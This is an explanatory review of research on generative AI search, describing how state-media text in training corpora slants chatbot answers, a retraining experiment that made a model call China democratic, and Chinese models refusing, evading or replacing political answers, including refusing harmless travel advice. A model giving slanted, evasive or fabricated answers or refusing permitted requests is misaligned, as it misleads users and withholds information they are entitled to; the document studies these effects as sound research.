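# How generative AI narrows the information people reach, and why its answers are hard to trace and check

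## How a generated answer is made, and where information drops out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in prose. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word from the words before it, and writes by repeating that prediction. Early chatbots wrote only from what the model had learned. Most chatbots can now also search the web, fetch some pages and write an answer from them, usually with links. This is called generative search, and it includes Google's AI Overview, the summary placed above ordinary search results.

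The companies report very large audiences. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Google's chief executive, Pichai, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, also had more than 1 billion monthly users. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* repeats Google's figure of more than 2.5 billion for AI Overviews. These are the companies' own counts, and the audiences overlap, so they can't be added together. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes, citing OpenAI's own study, that one person with several accounts or devices may also be counted more than once. The totals also don't separate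 people who ask factual questions from those who want help with code or a letter. Use of Google Search is growing too, and in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai credits AI with the fastest growth in queries for five years.

### From training text to displayed answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how the Covid-19 pandemic began. Two competing explanations are that the virus passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and that it escaped from a laboratory there. Nobody has proved either. The question goes through several stages before the answer appears, and information can be lost at each one.

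The developer first assembles a training corpus, the text the model learns from before release. An explanation that appears on many thousands of web pages influences the model more than one that appears in a few specialist papers, regardless of which is better. Languages with little writing online also have less influence. The corpus ends at some date, so the model learns nothing from investigations published later. Publishers can also block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research in which blocking was more common among reputable news sites than among misinformation sites. Most developers keep the corpus secret, so users can't inspect it.

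Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on ratings of its output. This shapes the tone and length of its answers and how it handles disputed subjects. Asked the Covid question, the model might always set out both explanations, keep to a health agency's position, or refuse to answer. Users see this behaviour, and sometimes a published policy, but rarely the examples and ratings behind it.

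The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. These may cover the date, the style of reply, or which kinds of source to trust. The operator is often the developer, but it can be another business that has built a product on a model it pays to use. Adding one sentence to the system prompt can change answers within the hour, without further training. Some companies publish their system prompts, but users usually don't see them.

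The system may fetch web pages or documents to use while answering, a step called retrieval, or it may answer using only what the model learned in training. If it searches, the model turns the question into search terms, an index returns candidate pages, and software passes some of them to the model. The choice of terms matters because "lab leak evidence" and "Wuhan market animals" would return different pages. Pages outside the index or behind a paywall may never reach the model.

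*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this source selection reduces the range of sources. The researchers put 11,000 real search queries to several systems, including ordinary Google Search and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with web search turned on. Google's first page held nine or ten links, while the OpenAI model cited a median of three sources. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of the model's citations, against roughly 10% of Google's links, while social media and forums made up 0.1%, against 13.4%. On the origin of Covid, leaving out nearly all social media and forums would remove a good deal of rumour and perhaps some first-hand testimony. The exact shares may be out of date, because the model is now old and the queries date from around 2018.

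The model then writes, drawing on the retrieved pages and on its memory, and nothing in the prose need mark where one ends and the other begins. Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly an answer used the pages it cited. They split 1,100 of the searching model's answers into 17,644 single factual statements, cut each cited page into blocks of about 100 words, and had a second model estimate the probability that a given block supports a given statement. The average of these probabilities is the page's score, *p*. For an answer with *K* cited pages, the measure of unevenness is

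EC = (1/*K*) × Σ |*p*ₖ − *p̄*|

where *p̄* is the mean score of the pages in that answer. Zero would mean that the answer drew equally on every page, and the searching model averaged 0.164. Pages under 200 words scored 13.4 percentage points below the mean for their answer, and pages over 800 words scored 3.9 points above it. Government pages fell 4.2 points short. A short page may simply hold less for an answer to use, and the researchers did not check the automatic scores by hand, so these numbers are better evidence of uneven use than of unfair use.

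Expressions of doubt can also drop out at this stage. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words in the model's answers from memory, but 1.5% when the same model could search. Words of certainty fell less, from 1.0% to 0.7%. Huang and colleagues infer that generated answers are more assertive than their sources warrant. That goes somewhat further than the comparison allows, since they compared the searched answers with answers from memory, not with the hedging in the cited pages. A model with a relevant page to work from may have good reason to hedge less. Their inference has some indirect support, because pages with more certain wording influenced the answers more. In an answer to the Covid question, removing a "possibly" would present a hypothesis as a finding.

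The last stage is the display of citations. The product's designers decide whether the user gets a link after each sentence, a list at the end, or no sources. Pages that the system fetched but did not use are often not shown. Earlier studies that Allaham and Diakopoulos review found citations that users could not click and answers that systems wrote without a live search. When the links work, this is the only stage an ordinary user can inspect, by opening the cited page and comparing it with the sentence beside the link.

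### Three meanings of bias

Researchers describe many of these losses as bias, but they use the word in different ways. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, define bias broadly as any systematic skew that causes harm. The word "systematic" matters because one lopsided answer may be an accident, while a lean in the same direction across many questions needs an explanation. The literature covers at least three different faults that fit this definition.

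Coverage can be unbalanced, as when an answer mentions both the market and the laboratory but gives the market four paragraphs and the laboratory one dismissive line. A researcher needs some standard of balance to call this a fault, and equal space is a poor standard when the evidence favours one side. Li and Sinnamon avoided the problem by measuring something narrower, whether the emotional tone of the question carried over into the response.

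A distorted fact, by contrast, can be checked without deciding how much space each theory deserves. If the answer states that investigators have confirmed a laboratory escape, a checker can show from the record that this is wrong.

Selective exclusion means that a system's answers regularly leave out one explanation or one type of source. Every sentence in such an answer may be true even though a key fact or view is missing, so a fact-checker who reads only the answer will find nothing to correct. This is probably the hardest of the three for a user to notice. To detect it, a user has to compare the answer with something outside it, such as a list of known positions, ordinary search results, or the answer to the same question in another language.

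### Where an answer came from, and whether it is right

Anyone who audits these systems also has to distinguish an answer's provenance, meaning whether its content came from a retrieved page or the training text, from its reliability, meaning whether that content is correct.

A chatbot might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia but give no source, so the user cannot tell where the answer came from. Another might name Sydney and link to a travel blog whose author made the same mistake. The user can trace that claim in a few seconds, but it is false. A working link therefore doesn't establish that a claim is true. For example, Allaham and Diakopoulos found pages that were probably machine-written among the sources cited by all four products they tested, and a citation can accurately reflect such a page even if the page is wrong.

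A linked page may support a sentence without being its source, because the model could have written the sentence from what it learned in training and the system could then have attached a suitable page. To the user, this looks the same as a sentence drawn from the page.

### One answer in place of a list

Concern about what search technology leaves out predates chatbots. In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically favour some sites and shut out others, partly by design and partly by accident. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, a 1999 study found that no leading engine indexed more than 16% of the web's estimated 800 million pages, and that all of them together covered only 42%. Indexed pages still had to compete for the ten places on the first screen, under ranking rules that the companies kept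 secret. Introna and Nissenbaum wanted the companies to disclose those rules in full.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* attributes to Goldman the reasonable reply that a search engine cannot avoid editorial judgement, and that users benefit when it skews results towards what they need. Every selection surely excludes something, but the complaint about secrecy still stands, because users who do not know the rules of selection cannot easily correct for them.

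The evidence has mostly gone against a second worry, that personalisation would create "filter bubbles". The activist Eli Pariser coined the term in 2011 for the danger that search engines and social media would show people more of what they already liked. Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review, found no support for the hypothesis and concluded that selection by algorithm generally leads to slightly more diverse news use. Nielsen's *New article looking at search engines as example of "automated serendipity"* (2018) summarised a four-country comparison in which people who found news through search used more sources, and a more even mix of left- and right-leaning ones, than people who did not. This is an association, although the researchers controlled for other factors.

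This reassurance does not carry straight over to generated answers. On Nielsen's account, search widened people's reading because it led them to outlets they would not otherwise have used. A ranked list lets the user choose among pages that disagree, and anyone who scrolls can still find the page in eighth place. A generated answer settles the disagreement, or drops it, before the user sees anything. It can also restate a page about the Wuhan laboratory without its caveats, whereas an old search engine could hide the page but not rewrite it.

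Huang and colleagues call the result an "answer bubble." Unlike Pariser's filter bubble, which varied from person to person, it varies between systems, so two people who put the same question to different products may get different accounts and have no reason to suspect it. Huang and colleagues did not study users, so their study does not show whether this leaves people worse informed. Someone who would have opened only one link might well learn more from an answer that draws on three pages.

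### What a test from outside can establish

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from black-box audits, in which researchers send questions to a system and study its answers without access to its internal workings. Li and Sinnamon ran a small, careful audit in June 2023. Each day for a week, they entered 48 popular search queries on climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media by hand into ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity, collecting 1,008 responses. They started a fresh session each time and used different public computers so that earlier use would not affect the results. In most cases, the same query still produced different responses over the seven days, so a screenshot of one bad answer proves little about how a system usually behaves.

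With enough repetition, an audit can establish how often something happens and whether it changes with the wording, topic or product, but it is much weaker at identifying causes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the model's design, its training data and its retrieval system. Their comparison of one model with and without search comes closest, because the underlying model stays the same. But turning on search may also add instructions that outsiders cannot see, so the measured difference cannot be attributed to search alone.

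How researchers access a model also matters. Huang and colleagues reached the OpenAI model through the interface for software developers, which gives a researcher control over the settings but may leave out the consumer product's system prompt. Allaham and Diakopoulos entered 712 queries on the same screens that the public uses, so their results are closer to what people receive, but they had less control over what produced those results. Both kinds of audit go out of date as companies change their systems. Bing Chat, for example, has been renamed since Li and Sinnamon tested it.

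The limits of auditing a chatbot from its answers are clearest when it refuses a question. An auditor can record that a chatbot declines a question about Covid's origins and count how often it does so in English and in Chinese, but can't tell from the refusal alone what caused it. Post-training, an instruction in the system prompt and a separate filter could each produce the same short apology.

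## Chinese state media in the training data of Western models

When a chatbot answers a question more favourably in one language than in another, the cause is also hard to identify. It might be the training corpus, post-training, or the opinions of the people who write in each language. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six linked studies to test whether state control of the press is one of the causes. They focus mainly on China, and argue that text the Chinese state wrote or arranged has entered the training data of American models and made their answers more favourable to the Chinese government, especially in Chinese. They tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not bound by China's rules for chatbots, so those rules are unlikely to explain any such slant.

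The paper acknowledges that none of the six studies is decisive alone. Each was meant to make up for a weakness in another, so the links between them matter as much as the separate results.

### State text in an open corpus

AI companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text in many languages. CulturaX is drawn from Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages often used to train models. The Chinese part of CulturaX holds about 189 million documents, each roughly one web page.

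The researchers also needed text they knew the state had coordinated, so they combined two sets. One held 530,694 newspaper articles, from both party and commercial papers, that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and carries approved news.

Software then cut every document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the counts. If *a* and *b* are the counts for two documents, their cosine similarity is

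cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

The result is 0 when two documents share no five-word sequence and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Waight and colleagues counted a result of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample by eye. Among pairs just above the cut-off, from 0.2 to 0.3, one saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

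About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was higher among documents that named particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%, while documents about soccer or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. The rates for political documents probably matter most, since a model learns how to write about Xi Jinping mostly from text about him.

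Most matches shared only some passages with a state text, and just 12% came from a known government or news site. Some of this text enters training data because certain outlets must carry government scripts and Common Crawl collects their pages. The researchers think it more often enters because standard official wording spreads across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each repetition. Removing every state outlet from a corpus would therefore leave most of this text in place.

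Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That comparison overstates the gap, because it counts any document that shares wording with state media but only those Wikipedia documents hosted at a Wikipedia address, leaving out text copied from Wikipedia to other sites. In their supplement, they ran the same text matching on 745,640 Wikipedia articles, and the ratio fell to about 12 to 1. This is still a large gap, and the better figure to quote.

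The method of counting also explains why another recent audit found a much smaller share. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a different corpus, FineWeb-2, for pages from the web addresses of known state outlets and found that they made up 0.2% of the Chinese text. In Waight and colleagues' figures, matched text on known government or news sites is 12% of 1.64%, also about 0.2%. The corpora and the lists of sites differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but the two audits don't contradict each other.

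### What commercial models can complete from memory

The CulturaX result does not show whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were trained on this text, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. Language models memorise a small part of their training data, and are more likely to memorise passages that recur often.

A statistical procedure picked out 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and had it produce the most probable continuation. They scored the continuation against the real ending by edit distance:

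*d* = (smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

Waight and colleagues treated a phrase as memorised if it scored under 0.4, where 0 is a perfect copy. Five models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet) completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. The rates for ordinary web phrases were no higher. The cut-off is rather generous, but about half of the memorised state phrases also scored under 0.2.

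Official Chinese prose is formulaic, and a sceptic could reply that the models were guessing the ends of slogans they had never read. The authors tested this by measuring how predictable each opening was. In a sample of about 9.5 million CulturaX documents, they found the different ways in which each ten-word opening continued and calculated the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of cases with continuation *i*. Entropy is zero if an opening has only one continuation, and it rises as the possibilities multiply. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.00241 for the ordinary ones, many of which seem to have been website boilerplate such as disclaimers about authors' opinions. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, and the models still completed at least as many of them.

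The researchers also took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models produced 50 near-copies of a passage's second half, a tiny fraction of the attempts, and 26 of them came from Claude 3 Opus. Four of the models could complete a message of condolence from Xi to Vladimir Putin after a fatal plane fire in Moscow. The researchers present the near-copies only as proof that the training data included some full state texts. They can't be used to determine how many such texts there were or which websites they came from.

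### Retraining a small model on scripted news

A model could memorise a slogan without its other answers being affected. To test for influence, the researchers had to change a model's training data, which they could do only with an open-weight model. They chose Meta's Llama 2 13B, partly because its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained it further on Chinese documents, saved a copy after every 6,400 documents, and gave each copy a short round of post-training in English so that it could answer questions. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model, which had received only the post-training.

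After being retrained on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Two equally favourable models would each score 50%. The figure measures how often the model's answer was more favourable, not by how much.

On its own, this would show little, because training on any Chinese text, or on any news about Chinese politics, might make a model warmer towards China. The researchers therefore retrained two more copies of Llama. They trained the first on articles from the same Chinese newspapers that matched the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length but did not come from a government script. The state controls these papers too, so this comparison isolates the effect of the scripting. They trained the second on general Chinese pages of similar length from CulturaX, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated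 text. This comparison shows how much of the change comes from training on more Chinese text.

All three collections made the model more favourable, and the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web pages both answered that it is. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system, and the model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. Not every answer followed this pattern. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules, while the one trained on general web pages praised the elections and wrongly described a multi-party system.

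The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share written characters with it. Answers shifted a good deal in Japanese, less in Korean, and somewhat in English. A repeat with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, led to the same conclusions.

The experiment exaggerates some features of real training. The researchers trained the model on the Chinese text last, and models tend to retain recent material better than old. To save computing time, they updated the model through a small set of added parameters. They don't know how closely their training resembles a commercial developer's. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, and that seems a fair description.

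### The same question in Chinese and English

OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders retrain their main models on a different corpus. But if a model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, as the Llama results suggest, the influence of state media should appear as a difference between its answers in Chinese and in other languages. In a preregistered test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on its subject without knowing which had originally been in Chinese.

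For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, though they leaned clearly towards the Chinese prompt on some of these questions and towards the English one on others.

Human rating is slow, so the researchers used language models as judges for a larger test of 828 prompts about six countries. The judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 68.8% of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for its GPT-4o. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear lean. Using judges from the same company as the models they rated is a weakness, though a correction based on a sample of human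 labels left the estimates largely unchanged.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts. Control over a developer may well affect a model's answers more than the composition of the web does, although this test can't separate the effects of DeepSeek's corpus from those of its post-training.

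Questions that researchers invent, such as "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?", may not resemble what people ask. Waight and colleagues therefore tested models on 822 real prompts that mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a separate sample of Chinese political prompts from WildChat, half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were requests for information or an opinion. A slanted answer to a writing request could end up in someone's homework. The study didn't examine whether these answers changed what users believed.

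### Press freedom in 37 other countries

China might be unusual, so the final study looked for the same pattern in other countries. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language. One government's media system is therefore likely to dominate the text in that language. Spanish would not qualify, because people in many countries write in it. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders, institutions and politics, in the national language and in English. They then compared the results with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

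In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more likely to be more favourable than those in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national-language answers were slightly harsher. The trend also held for most models when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the reference. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, so the languages don't simply make a model's answers more favourable to every government.

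The cross-national result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from free ones in wealth, in how much text they put online and in how well models handle their languages, and any of these could contribute. The Llama experiment provides a mechanism, but only for Chinese text. The cross-national pattern is one that this mechanism would produce, but there is no direct evidence that state media caused it in Vietnam or Turkmenistan.

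### Could Chinese text be more favourable without the state?

The most serious rival explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China's government than people who write in English. If so, a model that learned faithfully from both groups would show the same gap even with no propaganda in its training data.

The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, because even general Chinese web pages made the model more favourable. But the explanation is incomplete, because scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones on similar subjects from the same newspapers. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the gap in GPT-4o or Claude, and doing so would be hard because Chinese censors remove criticism from the web. The general pages therefore do not show what people would write if they were free to, and some of the apparent effect of ordinary Chinese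 opinion may also come from the state.

When the researchers translated Llama's post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. The gap in a commercial model may therefore also depend on how much post-training its developer did in Chinese, which outsiders don't know.

Waight and colleagues argue that their account best fits all six results together, and it probably does. They name two main limits. First, their collection captures only some of the state's direct interventions in the press and almost none of its indirect effects. This probably makes the 1.64% figure too low, but it also means that the scripted articles in the Llama experiment were more tightly controlled than typical state-influenced text. Second, nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media.

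### Newer models

Most tests of commercial models date from November 2023 to early 2025, and those models are now old. Waight and colleagues report replicating the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the cross-national audit on the newest models available when the paper appeared.

The memorisation rerun covered ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models memorised more, and that models still memorised state phrases better than general web text. The size of the increase is uncertain because the procedure changed. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much. They also counted a match anywhere in the response, whereas the original test checked only the beginning. They rescored the old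 responses in the same way, but a longer response is still more likely to contain a match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is more reliable because both went through the same procedure.

*Model Audit* describes how the Chinese and English comparison was rerun with a panel of six judges from five companies, which addresses much of the earlier concern about models judging related models. The researchers also added China to the 37 countries as a reference point. *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship across the 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power.

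The new cross-national figures are harder to compare with the old ones because *Cross-National Audit* leaves out every question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study sent refusals to the judges like any other response. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, and if those were the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may not be representative.

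### How free text tilts a corpus

State media's share of training data can grow without anyone planning to influence chatbots. Developers need an enormous amount of text, and the cheapest source is whatever a crawler can collect without paying or logging in. State outlets are publicly funded and exist to spread a message, so they have little reason to charge readers. Independent newspapers need revenue, so many put their articles behind a paywall, and some block AI companies' crawlers or, like the New York Times, sue over the use of their work. Each of these decisions is reasonable, but together they raise the share of state text in what crawlers can freely collect. Waight and colleagues add that censorship also raises this share by removing critical pages before a crawler can find them.

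Li and colleagues measured part of this change in FineWeb, a large English corpus. They counted pages from state-owned and public outlets, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC, and recorded whether the government controlled each outlet's editorial line. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share began to rise sharply in late 2024, as pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

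The 93% depends partly on how the outlets were labelled. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year, and in 2025 the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, moved from the independent group to the controlled one. With labels from 2022, the share still rises, from 33% to 82%. All these outlets together made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The study also leaves out private newspapers, so it doesn't measure the balance between state media and the press as a whole.

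The effect is likely to be greater in languages with little text online. State and public outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets accounted for more than half of each share. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence where it publishes a lot, in consistent wording, in a language that few others write in. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules, they found signs that public health agencies can also influence models in this way.

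Web search doesn't necessarily correct the tilt, because it can retrieve the same free pages. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, and gave them articles from state media. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country that published them, and English-language articles for foreign readers had the strongest effect. Agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy, fell in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source and rose in 2. When the models received articles from all the rival claimants together, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia.

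## Political questions that chatbots refuse

State media can slant a model's answers without its developer intending it. Refusals are more often deliberate, since developers use post-training and filters to control what a model will decline. Two studies published in 2026 measured refusals on political subjects. One compared Chinese and American models on questions about China, and the other asked ten models, most of them American, to criticise governments around the world.

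### Nine models and 145 questions about China

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested models in two rounds. In 2023 they compared three Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. In 2025 they added China's DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers drew their 145 questions from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Each question asked the model to describe a subject, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, mass detentions in Xinjiang or the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo. They put every question to each model in 100 separate conversations, but could not collect that many responses from Ernie Bot.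 Software counted a short response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and its classifications matched human judgement more than 90% of the time.

The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. A range in the last column covers different settings of one model or, for Llama 2, its two versions.

| Model | Refusals | Average length of remaining answers (characters) |
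|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 337 |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 447 |
| Llama 2 | under 3% | 318–328 |
| GPT-4 | under 3% | 382–390 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 513–518 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 965–998 |

The two groups differ clearly in their refusal rates, but not in the answer lengths reported in the study's supplement. Pan and Xu note that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even with refusals excluded, but GPT-4o accounts for most of that gap. DeepSeek wrote about as much as GPT-4, and ChatGLM wrote more.

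The researchers also counted answers that were "completely inaccurate", meaning they lacked the key parts of a correct answer. An answer about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, had to identify it as a novel and name its author. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the OpenAI models. The automatic scoring agreed with human judgement 83% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

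These wholly inaccurate answers took three forms, which Pan and Xu call refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a case of refutation, a Chinese model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng disputed the question, answering that no official information in China identified him as one and that everyone should obey the law. In a case of avoidance, a model described Chinese internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and said only that the government manages the internet according to law. In a case of fabrication, a model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This last answer may not have been deliberate, because a model trained on little text about a banned name may invent something.

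### China's rules for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Under Article 21, violations carry penalties set out in existing laws on data and network security.

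Technical standards turn these principles into a test. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, a company must submit a set of 2,000 questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them. The model can pass a sensitive question by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. But companies probably write those themselves, so a model can meet the 5% limit and still refuse many innocent questions that touch on a sensitive subject. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration.

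The regulator also checks on companies after they release their models. In its report on a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political content. The rules can therefore change both the training data and the topics a model refuses to discuss, which makes the effects of regulation hard to separate from those of training data.

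### Is regulation the cause?

Pan and Xu think that companies restrict their models to comply with these rules. Chinese models could also refuse more often because of the text they were trained on, weaker technology or the preferences of Chinese customers, so the researchers made three further comparisons.

They first asked the questions in both English and Chinese. All the models refused more often in Chinese, as they would if training on text from the Chinese web had made them avoid these subjects. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so the language of the training text can't be the whole explanation, though it could still be a large part of it. A Chinese developer may use more text from the Chinese web, and the retraining experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that such text can also affect a model's answers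 in English.

The researchers then looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects such as Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the Great Chinese Famine and China's charity law. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with American models shrank. This is good evidence that the Chinese models were not just less capable. It is weaker evidence against gaps in the training corpus, because the researchers chose these subjects partly by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them, so a Chinese corpus would presumably cover them too. The list of refusal phrases also included "I don't know", so if censors had erased a village protest from the web, a model that had no information about it could be counted as refusing.

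The third comparison uses ChatGLM because the tested version came out before the Measures took effect. It refused much less often than the later Chinese models, as one would expect if the rules increased refusals. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might also explain the difference.

The researchers acknowledge that their study is observational and doesn't show that regulation caused the refusals. Their main test used developer interfaces, so it may miss what happens in consumer apps. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, it responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject and then erasing the earlier conversation. Political control of some kind probably best explains the overall pattern, but the evidence can't separate the effect of the 2023 Measures from that of older web censorship or companies' own caution.

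### Newer Chinese models

A stronger test holds the model fixed and changes only the country in the request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on ten models from the United States, China and open-weight projects. The requests set the same political activity in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was set in China. Because the same model handled every version, general caution or technical weakness can't explain the difference.

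The researchers also varied whether a request criticised the government and whether it would help people organise. Organising had the larger effect on refusals, even when the user wanted help with a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. Missing training text is a poor explanation for these refusals, since a model can write an invitation to a rally without knowing about a banned event. Still, Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the refusals, and they warn that the average gap between Chinese and other models depends on which models a researcher includes.

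Companies differ in which political requests their chatbots refuse. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 recent models by asking them to write social media posts repeating various claims. The Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 but not Z.ai's GLM 5.2, were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts repeating criticisms of China that had a factual basis than posts repeating harmless claims.

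Some newer models replace the answer instead of refusing. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia and then described the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten subjects that most often produced this behaviour, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. The rates for GLM-5 were 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14% in both. These figures are rough because CEIAS ran each question once, used another AI model to score the answers, and ran the models through an intermediary whose suppliers may add their own instructions.

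Restrictions can also spread to other products. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its output. A business outside China could build on such a model without knowing about the censorship. Censorship can also affect unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect it did so because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

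### Requests to criticise governments

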